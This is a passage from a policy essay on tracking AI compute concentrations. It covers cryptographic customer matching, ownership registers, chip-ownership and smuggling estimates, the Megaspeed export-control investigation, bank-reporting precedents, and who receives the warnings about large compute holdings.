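A toy example shows that two providers can scramble a number in either order and get the same result. Each provider raises the number to the power of its secret key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the customer's number is 5 and the keys are 3 and 7. The first provider calculates 5³, which is 125, and keeps the remainder, 10. The second provider then calculates 10⁷ and gets 14. If the second provider goes first, it gets 17 from 5⁷, and the first provider then gets 14 from 17³. Real systems use far larger numbers, so neither provider can work backwards to a customer that only the other one has.

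In the case above, the four providers would learn that they shared a customer, but not that it had 1,200 chips in total. They could send the amounts for matching customers to a regulator, or use a more elaborate version that also adds up the amounts. A dishonest provider could add guessed customers to its list to find out whom its rivals serve, so someone would have to audit the lists.

The method can't match a customer that uses a different identity with each provider, such as a subsidiary with its own registration number. Providers would first have to learn who owns the subsidiaries, and the cryptography doesn't help with that.

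### Registers of owners and a register of holdings

A beneficial-ownership register lists the people who ultimately own or control each company. The United States began building one under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required many companies to tell the Treasury about anyone who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report. The four subsidiaries in the example could therefore be Delaware companies with no entry in the register.

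Even the original register would have given cloud providers little direct help, because the law opened it to government agencies and, with a company's consent, to financial institutions. To find out who owns a customer, a provider has to rely mostly on commercial databases, registers in other countries and the customer's own documents.

The provider still needs a rule for cases where it can't find out who owns a customer. Under the Affiliates Rule, according to National Law Review, an exporter that knows a listed party has a stake in a foreign customer, but can't tell whether it reaches 50%, must resolve the doubt, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies. A compute rule could similarly let a provider supply up to a few hundred chips to a customer whose ownership is unknown, but require proof of ownership before supplying more. This would give honest customers a reason to reveal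 their owners.

A central register would avoid much of the difficulty with antitrust law and cryptography. Every provider would tell one government agency about each customer at or above a low reporting level, and the agency would add up the amounts. If the level were 100 chips and an actor had 300 with each of four providers, the agency would receive four reports and could calculate the total of 1,200, provided it knew that they concerned the same actor. A customer that wanted 1,200 chips without appearing in the register would need at least 13 providers, or at least three if the reporting level were 500.

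The agency would then hold a list of every significant AI project in its country, which foreign spies would want. It would also need reports from companies that own their own chips. Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entities that run data centres, rather than the buildings themselves, so a company's sites would be listed together from the start.

Even a complete national register would miss chips abroad, while current US rules leave a gap at home. National Law Review points out that the November 2026 rule doesn't by its terms cover compute rented from a data centre inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. A Chinese company's rentals in Virginia and Malaysia would therefore not be added together. The worldwide chip registries in treaty proposals would close both gaps, but only for declared chips.

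### What public data can show about ownership

Researchers have traced much of the world's AI compute to its owners without any legal power to demand records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how much each large company holds. It starts from estimates of total chip sales, then uses company statements, financial disclosures and analysts' research to allocate the chips to owners. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* lists Google as the largest owner, with about 25% of all the compute sold since 2022. The five largest owners held 71% at the end of 2025.

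Including other identifiable owners, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or about 78%, according to the survey by Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 4.5 million would be enough for 45 clusters of 100,000 chips each. Smaller cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses probably hold many of these chips, but public data can't rule out a large unknown holder.

The data also contain errors as large as the holdings a threshold is meant to detect. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. The error barely changes the ranking of the largest companies, but it equals ten clusters at the Executive Order 14110 threshold. The estimates also omit Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, though these are far fewer than Google's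 or Amazon's.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they get almost all of it from the five largest owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* therefore estimates use separately, but only for five leading developers. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the industry, yet the plausible range for its compute runs from about 28% below the central estimate to 26% above it, a difference of more than 400,000 H100s in either direction.

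### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace to an owner, because everyone who handles them has a reason to hide the buyer. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about 1% to 8% of the world's AI compute. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world total and roughly what xAI had at the time. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range would be right only if reporters and prosecutors had found almost all the smuggled chips.

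An earlier estimate had little direct evidence to draw on. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model in a paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They concluded that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have entered China illegally in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). As part of this research, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s (CNAS, 2025). Grunewald and Fist call these figures patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers might exaggerate and several might advertise the same chips.

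Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the price MIRI's drafters used, the $3.2 billion gap equals the price of around 100,000 chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

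None of these methods identifies who has the chips now. One laboratory or a thousand small companies could have them, and only the first case would matter for an accumulation threshold.

Estimates for a whole country have the same limitation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and compute rented abroad to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Some of China's compute also appears in other countries' totals, because a rented chip in Malaysia has a Malaysian owner and a Chinese user.

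### How much each approach could assign

The figures above give a rough idea of how much compute each approach could assign. The last two rows are upper limits, not forecasts.

| Approach | Share of world AI compute | What it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from the five largest owners | about 71% | owners, and tenants if the reports list customers |
| Public estimates of ownership | about 78% | owners |
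| Public estimates of use by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | under 25% | users |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | well under 14% | large users based in listed countries |
| Worldwide register | about 97% | declared owners, and users if the register includes them |

The remote-access rule covers much less than China's 14%, because chips inside China aren't rented from a foreign data centre and many customers stay below 12 million TPP. The 97% limit for a worldwide register assumes that every country joins and that only smuggled chips are missing.

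The five largest owners of compute are all American. A US law requiring these five companies to report their own use and their large customers could link about 71% of the world's compute to both an owner and a user. Private set intersection and ownership registers would add little for customers everyone can already identify, such as OpenAI. They would help most with the other 29%, where a newcomer could rent from several smaller providers under several company names.

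## Who receives the warning, and do they act?

Even when officials can trace a large holding to one company, someone has to judge whether it is dangerous and respond before harm occurs. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before anyone could see how officials would treat its cluster reports. The best evidence therefore comes from related cases: the investigation of a company suspected of diverting chips to China, and the history of bank reporting.

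### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and took its current name in March 2023. Its filings, described in HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, show assets of $33 million in 2023 and $3 billion in 2024. If those assets had all been H100s at about $31,000 each, the company would have owned around 1,000 chips in 2023 and almost 100,000 in 2024. The real number was probably lower, but a threshold of 10,000 owned chips would very likely have flagged Megaspeed in 2024.

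In the year after June 2024 it bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies could use them remotely. This arrangement wasn't necessarily illegal, but sending restricted chips on to China would have been.

American officials noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed without using a threshold. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up the activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* adds that officials saw a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data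 centres it had disclosed. In September 2024 they visited a data centre run by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and found some chips still in boxes. They suspected that the chips might be on their way to China but had no firm evidence, and they passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. In August Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask about the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had authorised him to contact them. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that the investigators refused to meet him and that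 Kessler told them to continue according to the rules. Later that year the Justice Department took over and asked Commerce to suspend its own work.

The case became public in October 2025. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the US Commerce Department to investigate, citing a press report that Megaspeed had accounted for nearly 2% of its American supplier's worldwide data-centre sales the year before. Singapore's police then confirmed that they were investigating possible breaches of local law, as Cherney reported for Reuters.

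Nvidia's no-sell decision apparently didn't end the deliveries. Malaysian trade records for November 2025 show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. The processors may have come from earlier orders or through companies that build servers. Bloomberg put Megaspeed's total imports since 2023 at $4.6 billion or more, a figure repeated in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. A year later, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* put its purchases at up to $13 billion. The two figures may cover different periods or transactions, but the public still has only a rough idea of what Megaspeed bought.

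In November 2026, news organisations reported a past relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and he acknowledged it. US authorities suspect her of spying for China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that China calls the accusation groundless and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion.

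On 23 November, about two weeks after the first reports, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Senators of both parties and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticized the delay, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the six companies belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing an error and promised to challenge it.

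Twenty-six months had passed since the visit to the Malaysian data centre, long enough for 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak, to complete 10²⁶ operations more than twice. American suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything from chips to spare parts, but the listing doesn't recover chips the company already has. The listing's reach is also disputed. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a former White House official points out that it omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replies that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful.

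### Allegations and findings

Neither the blacklisting nor the joint statement establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of a crime, and the joint statement announced no charges against the company. C4ADS, a research group that traced Megaspeed's ownership, concludes only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China (C4ADS, 2026).

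Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, though his government is still looking into it. Megaspeed also claims that Singapore closed its investigation without acting against it, but Singapore's prime minister says in The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* that police are still investigating the company, although they released Alice Huang because they had no basis to prosecute her.

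Nvidia told the US government that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and found the hardware where it should be. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records suggested that the count had left out 50,000 chips sold through hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips were there. A supplier's inspection is therefore weak evidence unless an outsider can check how many chips the supplier should have been looking for.

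Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said some of the chips had reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data-centre project (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Her allegation was based on press reports.

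The most serious claims concern the Commerce Department. Four unnamed people told CBS News that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had nearly stopped in 2025. One of them put the number at 50 or 60 and said officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false". NDTV Profit notes that the known sequence of events doesn't show that Nvidia got favourable treatment or caused the transfer to the Justice Department.

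There is also a less sinister explanation for part of the delay. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was keeping more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks off the blacklist to avoid tension with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Officials therefore had warnings about many companies and chose not to use their best-known sanction. Reuters dates the last additions before Megaspeed to October 2025, a gap of 13 months, while CBS News' sources put the gap at 18 months.

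A compute threshold would have changed little here, because Commerce already knew enough to open a case. A threshold might have given it a more exact count in 2024, and a public duty to report might have made the delay harder to hide.

### What happened when nobody enforced bank reporting

Banks provide a longer record. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was poor. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting by banks rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive.

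Egan and Heim give no figure for the rise, and the penalty may not explain all of it. Congress was taking more interest in money laundering at the time and made structuring a crime the next year. But $500,000 was a small sum for a large bank, which suggests that banks responded mainly to evidence that regulators had started checking.

Cloud providers and chip makers, like banks, expect to stay in business for decades and have a lot to lose from a public dispute with the government, so a few early penalties might be enough to make them report. A company set up to move chips through a third country may have little reason to care about such a penalty. A $500,000 penalty would be about 0.01% of the value of the hardware Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed. The threat of prosecution probably matters more to such companies. The joint statement of November 2026 says that 17 defendants in six investigations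 face charges over smuggled semiconductors.

Enforcement can also start with a tip from someone who knows what is happening. A 2022 law increased the rewards for reporting money laundering. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes a separate Singaporean case about AI servers that began with an anonymous tip-off. A tip can reveal false paperwork or a hidden buyer that a chip count would miss, but officials can't rely on getting one.

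### What the export-control agency can do

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury office that receives a steady supply of reports from the banks, is a regulator, an investigator and an intelligence unit. Its 2024 budget was $229 million, with money for 350 staff, including people whose job is to read the reports. It exchanges information with similar offices through a network of 166 members.

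BIS has stronger powers over trade but less complete information. It can demand records from American sellers, bring administrative cases and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Abroad, it depends on other governments. Singapore says it doesn't enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, so its police are investigating only possible breaches of Singaporean law. Malaysia has required permits for exporting advanced American AI chips since July 2025, so its officials have their own legal grounds to look for diversion.

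A committee decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Federal Register, the Commerce Department chairs the committee, the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members, and the Treasury takes part where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Under these rules the other departments could outvote Commerce to add a company, but Bessent complained on television that Commerce "had the pen", which suggests that the department preparing a listing can delay it whatever the others think.

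Extra staff would help if investigators were short of time, but much less if the investigators who spoke to CBS News are right that they already had the cases and their superiors stopped them. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would force a decision on blacklisting within 30 days. That is a reasonable response to a case that dragged on for two years, though officials could still meet the deadline by deciding to do nothing. The largest clusters could also finish a major run before the deadline, since 100,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

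### Companies and states already above the level

A fixed threshold produces only one warning, when an actor crosses it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft long ago passed every level proposed so far, as did the United States and China, so checking only whether they exceed 100,000 H100s will give the same result every year. Officials who want new information about actors of this size have to track changes in their computing power.

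Growth is the easiest change to measure. Under a rule that required a new notice at every doubling, a company going from 758 H100s to 100,000 would send seven notices, but OpenAI could add about 1.7 million before its next notice. To catch such large additions, the rule could also require a notice for every additional 100,000 chips. Megaspeed's assets grew about ninetyfold in a year but were still modest beside those of the largest cloud companies, so a rule based on growth would have flagged it much more clearly than one based on size.

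An actor's share of the world's AI computing power shows whether it is gaining a lead over everyone else, which matters most to people worried about concentrated power. That share is too coarse a measure for finding a small dangerous project, because 1% of a world total of 20 million H100s is 200,000.

The most informative change may be a shift towards work that nobody can account for. A company with a million chips might report using 700,000 for cloud customers, 200,000 for recommendations and 80,000 for its own announced models, leaving 20,000 unexplained. If a year later the total is unchanged but 70,000 chips are unexplained, the company has crossed no threshold, yet those 70,000 could do 10²⁶ operations in about 41 days.

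Officials investigating Megaspeed examined this kind of difference when they compared its imports with its data centres. The method depends on honest accounts of the declared part. A company could hide a secret project by calling it customer work, so auditors would have to compare its claims with bills, power use and customers' records. For a state, the equivalent would be chips moving from civilian data centres to military ones, or to places inspectors can't enter.

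### When the government is also gathering compute

Most reporting rules send the warning to a government, which may want the compute for itself. Forethought describes the danger of a president using the strongest AI systems to seize power. Such a president's officials could use a list of every large cluster to identify which companies to take over.

A government can also have financial reasons to overlook a warning. The Trump administration planned to take 25% of the revenue from the H200 chips it let Nvidia sell to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*, so stricter controls would cost the Treasury money. According to lawmakers' accounts in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Jensen Huang said in closed testimony that the White House had solicited a $25 million donation from Nvidia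 for its new ballroom. People outside the administration might therefore not want it to be the only one that receives a warning, though neither the revenue share nor the donation request shows that anyone dropped a case in return.

The usual remedy is to send the warning to several recipients. Forethought wants legislators, independent auditors and others to be told about companies' strongest models, and reports on chips could go to the same people. Several departments already vote on blacklisting, but they all answer to the president, so they offer little protection against him.

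The Megaspeed case gives some support to this idea. According to CBS News, frustrated Commerce investigators began taking their cases to the FBI, an option they had only because the FBI also had the power to act. One case that started at Commerce concerned the server maker Super Micro. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which he denies.

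Having several receivers also caused trouble. The Commerce and Justice Departments, Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia all knew of the suspicions by mid-2025, and each could assume another was handling them. When the Justice Department began a criminal investigation, it asked Commerce to stop work that might have led to a blacklisting much sooner. Prosecutors often need secrecy and time to build a case, but a warning about compute may need a response within weeks.

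Legislators can't refuse a licence, but they can make inaction embarrassing. After Cotton's letter of October 2025, 13 months passed without a blacklisting. One came after two weeks of public scandal in November 2026. The attention can also become partisan. Singh reports in *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* that Representative Gregory Meeks promised that Democrats would get answers the following year if the current Congress didn't.

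One way to combine these lessons would be to make a single agency decide by a fixed date, and to send the report at the same time to auditors and both parties in the legislature, who could ask why if nothing happened. More copies would make a leak more likely, so legislators might get names and amounts but not the locations of the chips.

### Costs, and the replies to them

Bank reporting is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, almost 180 times the Treasury office's 2024 budget. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and has a commercial interest in a high figure. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a few customers of a few rich cloud providers. That is convincing for a threshold near the frontier of AI development, but much less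 so at 758 H100s, where providers have to investigate the owners of many ordinary businesses.

Customers may also object to the loss of privacy. Egan and Heim cite the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as a sign of how strongly technology companies and the public can resist government demands for access. Counting only chip-hours avoids the worst intrusion, but the report still shows how much a customer is spending on compute, which a start-up may not want the government or a competitor to know.

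Large companies will find it easier to comply than newcomers will, because they have compliance departments and their owners are known. A fixed threshold adds to this advantage, because a newcomer must answer questions when it crosses the threshold, while a company already above it, such as Google, faces no new ones. Setting the threshold high spares most small firms, and requiring notices based on growth would shift some of the work back to the largest ones. Neither would help a well-funded newcomer whose investors want to stay anonymous, but officials would also have the most reason to question that kind of company.

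Governments can also use chip controls to get things unrelated to dangerous AI, as the draft of March 2026 might have allowed. According to The Vanguard USA, Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, and may respond with import restrictions. Malaysia and Singapore are obvious candidates, yet American agents needed Singapore's police to inspect Megaspeed. Threatening these governments could make them enforce the controls more strictly, or less willing to share what they find.

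Some people see the leverage as a benefit. Egan and Heim cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the United States should sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards for AI. Allies would have more reason to trust such a policy if the standards were public and applied to American companies too. A reporting duty leaves much less room for bargaining than a licence, because the buyer doesn't have to wait for permission.
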